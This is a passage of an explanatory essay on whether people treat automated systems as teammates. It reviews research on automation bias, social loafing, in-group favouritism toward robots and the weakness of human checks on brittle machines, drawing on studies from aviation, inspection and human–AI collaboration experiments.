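# Treating machines as team members: in-group favouritism, social loafing and the human check on automated systems

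## The claim and the terms it uses

Many workplaces now give a person and an automated system the same job, one after the other. In electronics, for example, a robot arm can photograph circuit boards, mark suspected defects and pass the boards to a human inspector, who deletes any wrong marks and looks for defects the robot missed. According to *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), robotic vision has more endurance than human eyes and is sometimes more accurate. But it can miss the finest cracks, or mistake a grain of dust or a trace of oil for a crack, and people can often tell these apart fairly well. Two checks with different weaknesses should let fewer bad boards through than either alone.

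This works as planned only if the inspector is about as careful with a board the robot has already checked as with a fresh one. A laboratory version of the job, run by Cymek and colleagues, gives some reason to doubt this. People who worked after the robot found on average 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, while people who worked alone found 4.2 of the same five.

Psychologists have long known that people favour members of their own group, and that they try less hard at a task when others share it. Both findings come from groups of humans. If people also come to see a machine as a member of their team, both might apply to work with robots and software. Some writers on military AI conclude that a person whose job is to catch a machine's mistakes may therefore protect against them less well than the designers expect.

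### Machines, checks and errors

A *decision aid* is a system that reports, warns or recommends while a person makes the decision. The inspection robot is one, because its marks are suggestions that the inspector can remove. The cockpit display that warns of an engine fire is another, because the pilots decide whether to shut the engine down.

A machine has a *human in the loop* if a person must review or approve its output before that output takes effect. For example, a production line has a human in the loop if no board can leave the factory until the inspector has passed it. People sometimes use the phrase more loosely, to include lines where the boards ship without approval and the inspector looks at a sample on Fridays.

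*Brittleness* is the tendency of a system that performs well on familiar inputs to fail abruptly, often without warning, on unfamiliar ones. Suppose an inspection system trained on thousands of pictures of scratches, cracked capacitors and bad solder joints finds nearly all such defects. Then the factory changes its supplier, and the new boards have a kind of damage that appeared in none of the pictures. The system passes one damaged board after another. This differs from missing the occasional hairline crack, which is an ordinary limit of the equipment and happens at a fairly steady rate. A brittle system can go from very good to useless between one batch and the next, and the inspector's screen may show no sign of the change.

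The worry is older than today's machine learning. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on research from the 1990s, warned that decision aids "can not be programmed for every possible contingency". The report's example is a car computer that advises the driver to pull over because of possible engine trouble, whether or not the neighbourhood is safe. The programmers left that circumstance out. A system that learns from examples has gaps wherever the examples did not cover a situation, and those gaps are harder to list in advance.

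Skitka's report also distinguishes two errors that people make with decision aids. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not report it. An inspector makes one by passing a scratched board because the robot did not mark the scratch. A *commission error* is following a wrong instruction from a machine even though other information contradicts it. In 2000, the trade publication Aviation Today described a case in which pilots in a flight simulator received a false message that an engine was on fire. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, although researchers had reminded them that they could consult five other indicators of fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

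Both errors can come from *automation bias*, which means using a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. The term describes this behaviour without explaining it, and the claim about team members is one proposed explanation.

### The argument

Set out in steps, the claim runs as follows.

1. People who share responsibility for a task with a machine treat it as a team member.
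2. They therefore favour it as one of their own group.
3. They therefore put less effort into the task.
4. Both effects reduce checking where the machine fails.
5. So a human in the loop does not cure the machine's brittleness, and may compound it.

Premise 1 is about what people believe. A *team member*, or teammate, is a partner with whom a person believes they share a goal and an outcome. Organisations often use the word differently. A 2022 report by the US National Academies cites a definition of a human-AI team as people and AI systems that have to collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. By that definition, the inspector and the robot are a team as soon as the manager arranges the line that way. Premise 1 also requires the inspector to regard the robot as a partner with whom they share results, so an inspector who thinks of it as a tool has no teammate in this sense, even if the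 organisation counts the two as a team.

*In-group favouritism*, in premise 2, means judging or treating members of one's own group better than others only because they belong to it. If the robot has been right about ten thousand boards, a high opinion of it is accurate and isn't favouritism. The inspector would show favouritism by forgiving "our" robot a mistake that would count against another department's robot with the same record.

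The "therefore" in premise 3 refers back to premise 1, because people can loaf without liking their teammates. *Social loafing* is putting less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone. It often appears in the literature alongside *diffusion of responsibility*, which is feeling less responsible for an outcome because others share the responsibility. Loafing is a matter of effort rather than feeling, so an inspector could feel just as responsible as before and still search less closely.

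Premise 4 connects these habits to accidents. Loafing would mostly cause omission errors, because an inspector who searches less will miss defects that have no mark. Favouritism seems more likely to cause commission errors, because the inspector accepts doubtful marks. In either case, the premise requires the lapse in checking to occur on boards that the robot gets wrong.

Brittleness also makes this worse. If the robot made mistakes at a steady rate, an inspector would keep finding them and might stay alert. A brittle system can be right for months, which gives the inspector reason to relax, and then fail on a whole class of boards at once. The inspector is supposed to catch this kind of failure but has had the least practice at it.

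### From the cockpit to military AI

The argument began in aviation. By the 1990s the industry and the US safety agencies had pushed for more automation in the cockpit, largely because so many accidents involved human error. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, spent several years studying how the new aids affected their users. They suspected that automation might remove some errors and create opportunities for others. In one experiment, students in a simple flight simulation used a monitoring aid that failed to announce some events, and they missed more of those events than students who had no aid. The students who agreed most strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" also tended to make more errors of both omission and commission.

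Skitka's report discusses social loafing separately, in relation to human colleagues. Most cockpits have two pilots, and Skitka pointed out that people who share responsibility for a task tend to try less hard. This research on groups gave reason to expect that the second pilot would not notice what the first missed. The study that followed compared crews of two with people working alone. The second crew member made no measurable difference to either kind of error.

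It is a short step from there to counting the computer as the colleague. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, a researcher at NASA Ames, published the experiment with the monitoring aid as a journal article in 1999, and Aviation Today's account of it gives four possible explanations for the errors:

- People like to take mental short cuts, and the computer offers an easy one.
- They loaf, with the computer as a "team member" so to speak.
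- They feel less responsible for tasks that they share with it.
- They defer to it as an authority, partly because they think it is smarter than they are.

Social loafing and diffusion of responsibility were at first two of four possible explanations. The experiment compared people who had an aid with people who had none, and did not test the four explanations against one another.

That list does not include in-group favouritism, which entered the argument through writing on military AI, chiefly by James Johnson, a scholar of strategic studies. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Johnson applied nearly the whole argument to nuclear command and control. He discussed machines as "team members", favouritism and loafing, and warned that a human in the loop is "not a panacea". *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds* (Johnson, 2023) makes the link to the NASA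 research explicit. It cites the 1999 study for the prediction that soldiers who overrate an AI system may loaf when they work with it on tasks such as finding targets or gathering intelligence. Johnson also calls AI technology "brittle" in that article.

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, by Cummings, looks at decision aids with military uses in mind and warns that accountability may erode if a computer weakens its user's sense of moral responsibility. That is close to the third explanation on the 1999 list, but Cummings describes a different harm, because an officer who feels less answerable for a strike is a problem even if the officer checked everything.

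### Where the steps can come apart

Evidence for one premise of the argument does not support every premise, because one can be true while another is false.

If an inspector sees the robot as a teammate, premise 1 is true, but premise 2 fails if the inspector is as hard on teammates as on anyone else. Premise 3 could also fail, and a robot teammate might even make the inspector more careful. Cymek and colleagues note that working with others sometimes improves performance, because people do simple, well-practised tasks better in the presence of others and may work harder to outdo a partner when everyone can see who did what. Several studies have tested whether robots have the first of these effects, and at least one found that they do.

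Effort can also fall without a team. A person who has used a reliable smoke alarm for years doesn't check the house for smoke. They rely on the alarm because it works, not out of loyalty. An inspector may likewise relax behind a robot because it is nearly always right. The result on the boards would look just like premise 3, but premises 1 and 2 would play no part in producing it.

Premise 4 can also fail on its own. Suppose the inspector knows that the robot is poor at finding hairline cracks and excellent at everything else. The inspector could skim most of the board and study the places where such cracks form, which would take less effort overall and might catch just as many defects. Reduced checking is dangerous when people check too little where the machine is weak. Whether they do depends on how well they can identify its weaknesses, which they often can't do with a brittle system.

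The conclusion does not need the first three premises. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats people's tendency to rely too much on AI systems as an obstacle to using them safely. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, traces the real risks of military AI to how people use it and sometimes over-rely on it. Someone could accept all of this and still think that talk of machines as teammates is irrelevant. People might also favour their machines and loaf when working with them, and the human check might still be well worth having.

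The word "compound" in the conclusion has a weak and a strong meaning. In the weak sense, working with the machine makes the person a poorer checker, so the check removes less of the danger than it would if the person searched as they do alone. In the strong sense, the machine and its human checker together are more dangerous than the machine would be with no human check. That could happen if, for example, managers dropped other tests because they counted on the inspector. Suppose a robot misses five defects, and the inspector behind it finds three where an inspector working alone would have found four. If nothing else changes, the weak claim is true and the strong one is false, because two defects get through instead of one, but all five would have got through without an inspector. Johnson (2024), in *Is there a Human in the Machine?*, repeats the warning about loafing and still recommends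 keeping humans in the loop as fail-safes. That advice fits the weak meaning but would be hard to defend under the strong one.

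## When people treat a machine as a team member

The argument's first premise is that people who share responsibility for a task with a machine treat it as a team member. This premise is about how the inspector treats the inspection robot, not whether the robot meets an expert's definition of a teammate or the company calls it one.

### Computers as social actors

Much of the evidence goes back to "Computers Are Social Actors" (CASA), a research programme that Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University began in the early 1990s. Its central claim is that people apply social rules to computers even though they know computers are not people. Johnson and Gardner (2007) describe the method in *The Media Equation and team formation*. The CASA researchers took a finding about how people treat each other, replaced "person" with "computer" in the theory, reran the original experiment with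 a computer in one of the human roles, and checked whether the finding still held.

In one of these studies, people rated a computer's performance more kindly when that computer asked for the rating than when they answered on a different one, much as people praise someone's work more warmly to that person than to others. Most participants in the research programme were experienced computer users with a university education, and they firmly denied that they would ever behave this way. The researchers attribute the behaviour to habit. Computers use words, respond to what people do and fill jobs that people used to fill, and these cues may be enough to trigger social routines without much thought.

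If that is right, asking inspectors whether the robot is a colleague or a tool won't establish whether they treat it as a team member. Some who answer "a tool" may still defer to it as they would to a colleague, so experimenters have to record what people do as well as what they report.

### The desert survival experiment

*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) applied the recipe to teams. Research on human groups had pointed to two things that make people feel and act like a team: a shared label, such as a team name, and *interdependence*, where one partner's result depends on the joint result.

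The experimenters varied team membership and shared evaluation separately among 56 students. They told some students that they belonged to the "blue team" and would work with a teammate, the "blue computer". Others heard that they were a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". In each group, some students expected to receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest expected to be evaluated only on their own work.

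Each student then imagined being stranded in a desert and ranked twelve objects by their value for survival, including a flashlight, a compass, a loaded pistol and two quarts of vodka. The student saw the computer's ranking, exchanged comments with the computer about each object and made a final ranking. The computer's comments were the same in every condition. A fixed rule generated its ranking from the student's own, so every student faced the same amount of disagreement. For example, the object a student had put second always came fifth. The rule didn't use any information about desert survival, so a student who moved towards the computer's ranking was moving towards a reordered version of their own.

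The results are F values, which compare the difference between conditions with the variation among people in the same condition. With 56 participants, a value above about 4 would arise by chance less than one time in twenty, and a value near or below 1 gives no evidence of an effect.

| Outcome | F for shared evaluation | F for team label |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of being a team | 12.46 | 0.88 |
| Felt similarity to the computer | 10.64 | 0.02 |
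| Own cooperativeness | 27.90 | 0.02 |
| Openness to influence | 14.34 | 0.02 |
| Quality of the computer's information | 8.62 | 0.96 |
| Friendliness of the information | 4.92 | 0.62 |
| Conformity of the final ranking | 10.80 | 0.23 |

Shared evaluation affected every outcome the experimenters measured, but the label had no effect. Conformity is the most informative outcome because it is the only one that measures behaviour rather than questionnaire answers. Shared evaluation accounted for roughly 17% of the variation in how closely students followed the computer (F = 10.80). Nass and colleagues published no average rankings, so it is hard to say how many places on the list this amounts to.

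The seven outcomes are also less independent than they look. The scales for cooperativeness and openness to influence both include students' desire to agree with the computer and their responsiveness to its suggestions, so a student who scored high on one was bound to score fairly high on the other. Students who expected the same mark as the computer might also have conformed because they supposed the markers wanted to see agreement, rather than from any sense of partnership. That would not so easily explain why the same comments seemed friendlier.

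The experimenters were surprised that the label had no detectable effect, since labels work well in human groups. They thought theirs was strong enough, and suggested that a label may work only if it makes people feel interdependent. But the label also made no detectable difference among the students who shared an evaluation with the computer. Later summaries sometimes miss that the shared evaluation, not the label, led people in the 1996 experiment to view the computer more positively. *Talking body*, a paper on virtual agents, lists among the early CASA findings that people viewed a computer more positively when it was labelled a teammate.

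The result suggests that on the inspection line, the "Team 4" sticker would do little to create a feeling of teamwork, while a bonus tied to how many bad boards get past both robot and inspector might do a lot. Nass and colleagues pointed out that people who use a computer for a task nearly always depend on its performance already, so a designer who wanted to create that feeling would only need to draw attention to this dependence. The evidence is limited, since the study tested only 56 students for 50 minutes each, but it is the most direct test of the premise from that period.

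### Like a person, or only somewhat like one

Nass and colleagues concluded that being in a team with a computer has the same effects as being in a team with a human. But none of their students worked with a human partner or thought they did. Nass and colleagues compared their results with older experiments on human groups, which used different participants, tasks and measures. Johnson and Gardner argue that the CASA method can show that people behave in the same way towards computers and humans, but not that they do so to the same degree. To compare the degree, an experimenter has to keep the procedure identical and change only what participants believe about their partner.

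*Media Inequality in Conversation* (Shechtman and Horowitz, 2003) used the same desert task. In the study, 130 students discussed their rankings by text with a partner whose replies all came from a script. Some students believed the partner was a computer program, and others believed it was a student in the next room. Those who believed they were talking to a person wrote more (about 35 words per comment against 28) and took longer (89 seconds against 72). They also made more remarks about the relationship itself (compliments, advice, questions, personal disclosures and insults), averaging 11.9 against 2.8.

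Students rated both kinds of partner as equally expert, so respect for the partner's competence does not explain the gap. The oddest result was that when the script was domineering, assertive students started arguments if they thought their partner was a person, but stayed calm if they thought the same words came from a program.

So people were somewhat social with the program and much more social with the person. The students had no shared evaluation, so it is unclear whether one would have narrowed the gap. Johnson and Gardner describe several similar comparisons that found a difference of degree, and one, by Jettmar and Nass, that found opposite effects. People who felt confident about a task did better when they believed a person was monitoring them and worse when they believed a computer was. This suggests that a machine's presence may not affect the inspector's effort in the way a colleague's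 would.

In the classic experiments on arbitrary human groups, participants know that a second group exists, but the 1996 students had no rival team. Johnson and Gardner therefore also tested the team label with a red team and a blue team, marked by coloured cards, signs and screens. Sixty students either worked alone, joined a team of people, or joined a team that included the computers. Across all 60, the condition made no significant difference. The 28 with the most computer experience enjoyed the tasks more when they were on either kind of team. But these students thought less of the computer's information when it was on their team, and kept their answers further from its suggestions.

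Johnson and Gardner still count this as a social response, because people can be harder on a disappointing member of their own group than on an outsider. They may be right, but if following the computer and rejecting it both count as treating it like a teammate, it is hard to see what result would count against the idea. The finding also comes from splitting a small sample after the main comparison showed no effect. If it is real, it is a problem for the argument about human checks, because these students became more critical of a machine on their own team.

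The findings may also be out of date. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the programme's original study and found that participants no longer treated desktop computers as if they were human. Heyselaar suggests that the effect may occur only with technology that is still new. A follow-up preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, found no effect in adults aged 18 to 29 but a continuing one in older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51. The proposed reason is that the effect fades as people become familiar with the technology. Johnson and Gardner had argued nearly the opposite, that practice makes people respond more automatically and therefore more socially. The two views differ on whether an inspector in the tenth year of the job would be more or less likely than a new one to treat a machine socially.

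Neither result rules out an effect with chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, a 2026 paper, acknowledges the failed replication but still expects people to respond socially to chatbots because chatbots are newer and give richer social cues. There is a little evidence that the effect is fading with chatbots too. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* describes a near-repeat of a 2019 experiment on chatbots with a human conversational style. The repeat reproduced only part of the original result, and the effects were generally smaller.

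### Experiments with AI agents

The computer in the 1996 study could only show prepared comments. An AI agent ought to be easier to see as a partner, because it can write, edit and argue alongside a person.

Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, placed 905 people in three-person discussion groups, some of which had one or two AI members. The experimenters did not tell participants this, and participants were poor at identifying the AI members. A contrarian AI made people feel less safe speaking up in the group, and a supportive one improved the discussion. Participants responded to the AI much as they might to a colleague, but presumably many of them thought it was a person, unlike an inspector who knows that the robot is a machine.

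In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) studied a situation closer to the inspector's. In October 2024 they had 2,234 people create advertisements for a think tank's annual report, 1,258 of them with an AI agent and 976 with another person. Partners shared a chat window and a workspace for 40 minutes. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could do everything a human partner could except submit an ad. Participants were told only afterwards whether their partner was a person or an AI, but 94.5% of those with an agent had already recognised it as one.

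People with an agent sent 56% more messages than people with a human partner, with a larger share about the task and a smaller share of social and emotional talk. They also made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and left 58% of the writing to their partner, compared with 50%, by definition, in human pairs. They were more inclined to give instructions, while people with a human partner apologised for fetching coffee and negotiated over colours.

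Some of this delegation looks like people learning what the agent was good at. When people praised the agent's work, its share of the writing was 6.6 percentage points higher in the next few minutes than in the few before, and nothing similar happened in human pairs. But people who left more to the agent submitted fewer ads, and Ju and Aral suggest that heavy delegators may have been less engaged. These are correlations, and the experimenters did not ask participants whether they felt they shared a goal or a result with the agent. People also hand work to subordinates and household appliances, so delegation alone does not show that they saw the agent as a teammate.

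Participants with an agent produced 50% more ads per person, with better text and worse images. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them nearly five million times, and found no overall difference in performance between the two kinds of team. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it can't test for social loafing, which requires comparing how hard people try with an agent and by themselves.

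In another experiment, teams performed worse with a supposed AI teammate. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task Affects Team Performance*, had teams of three steer a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One member controlled left and right, another up and down, and the third the speed, so no one could succeed alone. Ten teams consisted of three people. In twelve others, two people flew with "Alice", whom the experimenters introduced as a state-of-the-art AI. Alice was actually an experimenter who was an expert at the task and spoke through a voice changer.

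The teams with Alice passed through significantly fewer rings than all-human teams (F = 23.278), though the gap was clear only on the harder rings. The two people flying with Alice talked less than people in all-human teams and pressed their controls more often, although Alice's own rate was about normal. Even though their teams did worse, their trust in Alice rose over three sessions, and by the last they rated Alice about as helpful as other teams rated a human in that seat.

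The two kinds of team differed in more than whether people believed they had an AI teammate, so that belief alone may not explain the worse teamwork. Alice flew with a keyboard and an ordinary monitor, while the human pilots wore headsets, and Alice's altered voice may have been harder to work with. Qin and colleagues also excluded 13 of their 23 all-human teams because of missed sessions or equipment trouble, but only one of the 13 teams with Alice. If the teams that attended all three sessions were also better organised, that would explain part of the gap. Still, the teams with Alice had an expert in the third seat, which should have given them an advantage.

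Real interdependence did not make people behave as they did in a human team. Qin and colleagues interpret the extra button-pressing as an attempt to make up for the AI's perceived shortcomings, and it doesn't look much like slacking.

People can treat a machine as a teammate in some ways and not in others, so these findings don't make the premise simply true or false. In 1996, students who shared an evaluation with a computer gave more weight to its suggestions. In two later experiments, people who thought their partner was a machine gave a smaller share of their conversation to social remarks, and in the spacecraft task they also talked less overall. A safety argument depends on whether people defer to the machine and whether they put in less effort because of it, and an inspector could do both without socialising with the robot.

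### Teammate or tool

Researchers who design human-machine teams disagree about whether "teammate" is the right word. The National Academies committee that studied military uses of AI defends it. In the committee's view, an AI system must be capable of interdependence to be a team member, and it must have some autonomy, meaning that it can carry out its part without step-by-step control. The committee does not count a gun, a helmet or a map as a team member, even though a soldier may rely heavily on it.

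Other researchers whom the committee cites also require two-way communication about goals and reasons, and some shared understanding of the task. Wynne and Lyons ask instead how far a person perceives a machine as a benevolent, communicative and interdependent partner rather than an instrument. Their measure is more relevant to the premise because it concerns how people see the machine.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks calling a machine a "teammate" does harm. He argues that a perfect teammate sounds appealing, but designers may be unable to deliver one, and users may end up misled and disappointed. He prefers names such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make it clear that the machine serves a person's goals and that the person stays in control. The committee cites Groom and Nass (2007) for similar points. Clifford Nass also worked on the 1996 study in which students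 warmed to a computer. His two positions are consistent, because people can treat a machine as a teammate even when it is poorly suited to the role.

The committee accepts much of the objection, including that current AI falls well short of an effective teammate, and it wants humans to keep authority over the system. But it replies that team members have never had to be equals. Military teams have long included animals, and the search after a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021 involved people, dogs and drones with quite different abilities. In the committee's view, thinking of the machine as a teammate reminds designers to plan for coordination and mutual back-up.

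The two sides are partly addressing different questions. The committee is mainly concerned with what designers should build, and Shneiderman with what users will expect. His worry is justified only if the word changes how people behave, and the experiments on labels give little evidence that it does. In 1996 the team label changed nothing. In Johnson and Gardner's study it made a difference only among experienced computer users, who thought less of the computer's information when it was on their team. These results are only weakly reassuring, because a label in a short experiment is much less exposure than years of advertising and job titles. But the 1996 result suggests that a company could drop the word and keep the effect, if people's results still depended on the machine's.

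A warning light fails the committee's test. A pilot may depend on it completely, but it takes no account of the pilot and can give only one message, so it belongs in the same category as the helmet and the map. The computer in the desert experiment was not much better qualified, since its comments were canned and its list was shuffled. Yet students who shared an evaluation with it still reported feeling like a team. People can therefore respond to a machine as a partner even when it is not capable of teamwork.

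An autopilot has some features of a team member. It flies the aircraft without step-by-step control, and its work has to fit together with the pilot's. But its communication is limited. An ordinary autopilot can accept a heading and sound an alert, but it cannot discuss why the pilot wants to descend. Pilots might give it a nickname, but that would be weak evidence that they treat it as a team member. Nass and colleagues distinguished shouting at a car or naming it, which people do briefly and knowingly, from the responses in their experiment, which lasted the whole session without the students noticing.

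A software-writing agent meets nearly all of the committee's standard, so it has a good claim to be a team member. It takes on a task in ordinary language, changes the code, runs tests, asks questions and reports back, and the product works only if its part and the programmer's fit together. But if the product fails, the complaints go to the programmer, who could reasonably think of the agent as a contractor who never has to come back and fix anything. Some programmers may well do so, given that Ju and Aral's participants were more willing to instruct an agent than a human partner. Others may come to feel that they and the agent succeed or fail together. It is not possible to tell from the agent's abilities alone which programmers will check its code less carefully.

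## In-group favouritism towards machines

The argument's second premise is that people favour a machine teammate because it belongs to their group. An inspector may also like the inspection robot for its pleasant voice, or trust it for its record. Favouritism is only the part of that good opinion that would disappear if the same robot belonged to another department. To detect it, an experimenter has to change the machine's group and keep everything else the same.

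### Groups based on almost nothing

The method comes from research on people. Henri Tajfel, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, randomly divided boys into two groups, which the boys believed reflected their taste in paintings, as Banyard and Grayson explain in *Experiments in intergroup discrimination (Tajfel 1970)*. In experiments of this kind, each participant divides money between a member of their own group and a member of the other. In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) found that people favoured their own group when they handed out real rewards and penalties, even though the experimenters had tried to rule out self-interest and old hostilities as motives.

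Muzafer Sherif had earlier set groups at holiday camps against each other in contests that one side had to lose. Tajfel and Turner (1979) cite the Bristol experiments as a clear example of discrimination without any such conflict.

People show a modest bias towards their own group. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014), a meta-analysis, pooled experiments in which people could give up something of their own to benefit someone else. They cooperated more with members of their own group, with an effect size of d = 0.32, which means the gap between the two averages was 0.32 times the typical spread among individuals. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a person dealing with an insider would be more cooperative than a person dealing with an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if membership made no difference. The bias came more from helping insiders than from harming outsiders.

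The effect was also larger when each person's result depended on what the other did (0.42) than when one person gave and the other simply received (0.19).

Psychologists disagree about what this difference means. According to *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination* (2016), Tajfel's method suppresses any expectation of personal benefit or of favours in return. Rabbie, Schot and Visser disagreed. Participants received money from others as well as giving it, so anyone who expected group members to favour each other had a selfish reason to do the same. *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm* describes this objection and a supporting experiment by Locksley, Ortiz and Hepburn, in which favouritism stopped when participants heard that the other group had been more generous to them in earlier rounds.

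*Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* describes how Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues repeated part of Tajfel's study but promised some participants a fixed payment, whatever the others decided. This removed the selfish reason for favouring their own group, and those participants no longer favoured it.

There is also some evidence that people simply prefer insiders. The meta-analysis found a slight bias even where nobody's result depended on anyone else's. In other experiments, people helped insiders more than outsiders, and the researchers detected no difference in this bias between private and public decisions. Expected repayment therefore seems to explain much of the effect, but perhaps not all of it.

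This matters for machines because an inspection robot can't return a favour. People who favour their own group only in the hope of repayment have no good reason to favour a robot, though they might still do so out of habit. If people just prefer their own side, the robot could benefit as much as anyone. The gap between 0.19 and 0.42 also resembles the result of the 1996 desert experiment, where a team label had no detectable effect on how students treated a computer but a shared evaluation did.

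### Robots on one's own side

Friederike Eyssel and Dieta Kuchenbrandt tested whether people extend this bias to machines in *Social categorization of social robots* (2012). According to Jarrett's *Robot prejudice* (2012), 78 German students thought they were helping to improve a prototype social robot. All saw the same pictures. Half learned that the robot was called Armin, a typical German name, and came from Germany. The others learned that it was called Arman, a typical Turkish name, and came from a Turkish university.

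Students who saw "Armin" rated the robot as warmer and better designed, and thought it had more of a mind. They also felt closer to it and were more willing to live with it.

Some of the students may have assumed that German engineers build better robots. That belief about quality, even if prejudiced, could explain the higher rating for design, but it explains less convincingly why Armin seemed to have more of a mind. Jarrett regrets that the experimenters did not measure the students' prejudice against Turkish people. Without that measure, it is hard to tell whether the students felt some bond with the German robot or just transferred a dislike of Turkish people to a picture of a machine.

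A follow-up avoided this problem by leaving nationality out. Forty-five people learned that NAO, a small humanoid robot, belonged either to their group or to another one. The groupings had no social meaning. People who shared a group with the robot evaluated it more favourably, attributed more human qualities to it and were more willing to interact with robots in general. The experimenters measured how human the robot seemed using reaction times, which are harder to adjust out of politeness than questionnaire answers.

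People also take sides emotionally. In *Empathy and schadenfreude in human–robot teams* (de Jong, Hortensius and colleagues, 2021), people played a competitive reaction-time game in arbitrary teams, some of which included robots. The experimenters measured how players felt after each round. Across four experiments with 361 people in total, players felt more empathy for their own side and more pleasure at the other side's misfortunes.

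In all of this research, people learned which group a robot belonged to and then reported or revealed how they felt about it. The findings support the premise that people can favour a machine just because it belongs to their group. But the people in the 2012 study had only seen a picture of the robot, and an inspector who has repeatedly cleared the same jam from the same robot may feel differently about it.

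### Machines compared with people

An inspector might favour their own department's robot over another department's robot, and perhaps over its staff, but still put human colleagues first. *Sharing a work team with robots* (Savela, Kaakinen and colleagues, 2020) cites Fraune, Šabanović and Smith (2017) among the evidence that people may prefer robots to out-group humans, which would mean that group membership can matter more than being human. But *Our Robots, Our Team* (Fraune, 2020) notes that in past research people favoured the humans in their own group more than the robots in it.

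Savela and colleagues also tested whether people identify less with a team that includes robots. They asked 1,003 people in the United States to imagine joining a new five-person work team. The other four members were four humans, three humans and a robot, or four robots. Participants rated statements such as "I am glad to be a member of this team" on a scale from 1 to 7. Average identification was 4.88 with no robots, 4.67 with one and 3.85 with four.

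One robot therefore made little difference. The drop with four robots was much larger, but those participants were also imagining a job with no human colleagues, and they may have minded that more than they minded the robots. Scores fell most on questions about similarity, such as whether team members had a lot in common, from an average of 4.76 to 3.30, which seems sensible when everyone else on the team is a machine. People with a positive attitude towards robots identified more strongly with the mixed and all-robot teams.

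Nobody in this study worked with a robot, so it can't show how people feel after working with one for a month. But it suggests that a manager cannot create an in-group just by listing people and machines on the same team.

Economic games test how people behave when favouring someone means giving something up. For *Do As I Say, Not As I Do* (2016), de Melo, Marsella and Gratch gave 194 people twenty lottery tickets per game and asked how many they would offer a partner. If the partner refused the offer, both players got nothing in one game, but only the partner got nothing in the other. Some participants thought the partner was another person and others thought it was a computer agent making decisions for another person, but all of them played against the same script.

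On average, people offered 7.13 tickets to a human and 6.29 to an agent. The difference is less than one ticket, but it is interesting because the agent was supposedly acting for someone, so people had no obvious reason to think its tickets would be wasted. De Melo and colleagues suggest that the agent made the person behind it feel more distant. They also cite earlier games in which people favoured humans over computers that played on their own behalf.

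Giving less to a computer isn't quite the same as treating machines as an out-group. In Tajfel's experiments, both groups consisted of people, and participants could tell them apart only by arbitrary labels. Someone who gives less to a computer may just think that it has no use for money. That explanation is less likely in the 2016 experiment because there was a person behind the agent, though a participant who had forgotten about that person might still have thought this way.

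A larger experiment found no difference in bias between people and AI. In *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans* (2025), Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues tested 500 people online. Dots appeared briefly on a screen, and participants guessed whether there were more or fewer than a given number. They then divided resources, taking into account whether another person or an "AI agent" had supposedly made the same guess. Scores ran from −12 to 12, where 0 meant no bias and 12 meant the strongest possible preference for an agent that agreed with the participant.

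Participants who dealt with the AI scored 3.46 on average when the alternative to favouritism was giving out as much as possible in total, and 3.04 when it was an equal split. Those who dealt with a human behaved almost identically. The estimated difference between the AI and human conditions was 0.047, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.61. Zhuang and colleagues had predicted more discrimination against the AI, partly because of *algorithm aversion*, people's tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. Participants' trust in AI, measured by questionnaire, did not predict how they divided the resources.

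The design may explain why this result differs from the 2016 one. Participants gave away nothing of their own, and they knew almost nothing about the AI, which did not exist. The instructions for the two conditions differed only in whether they mentioned a human or an AI agent. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that people may start by treating humans and AI agents alike and stop as they learn more.

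The bias in this study also depended on agreement rather than group membership, since the experimenters did not assign anyone to a group. An inspector who came to like a robot for confirming a first impression would not be favouring a team member, but the effect on checking could be similar, because nobody is likely to recheck a board that both have passed.

### From favouritism to weaker checking

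Favouring a machine is different from failing to catch its mistakes. An inspector who favours the robot might still catch and fix a mistake, but not report it because "our" robot is usually fine. The board would be safe, but the engineers might not learn until much later that the robot had started to fail on a new kind of board.

Research on human groups also gives a reason to expect more careful checking. In the *black sheep effect*, people judge a bad member of their own group more harshly than an equally bad outsider, supposedly because the bad member threatens the group's image. An inspector who felt this way about the department's own robot would find its mistakes slightly embarrassing and would watch it more closely.

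In 2019, Steain, Stanton and Stevens tested this with robots in *The black sheep effect*. Psychology students at Western Sydney University played a video version of the shell game, in which players track an object hidden under one of several fast-moving cups. Two identical NAO robots sat beside each student. The researchers told the students that "Psyc Bot" used an algorithm from psychologists at their own university, while "Eng Bot" used one from engineers in Cape Town. In fact, an experimenter in the next room controlled both.

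After the student chose a cup, a robot could disagree and suggest another, and the student then gave a final answer. The experimenters recorded how often students switched to a robot's answer, so this study is more relevant to how people check machines than studies that measured only feelings or gifts.

The first experiment, with 18 students, tested for ordinary favouritism. When students chose which robot to ask to restart the game after a break, they picked Psyc Bot 33 times out of 45. At the end, 15 of the 18 picked it for a further task. They also placed their chairs about 14 centimetres closer to it. But they were no more likely to switch to its answers than to Eng Bot's (F = 0.17).

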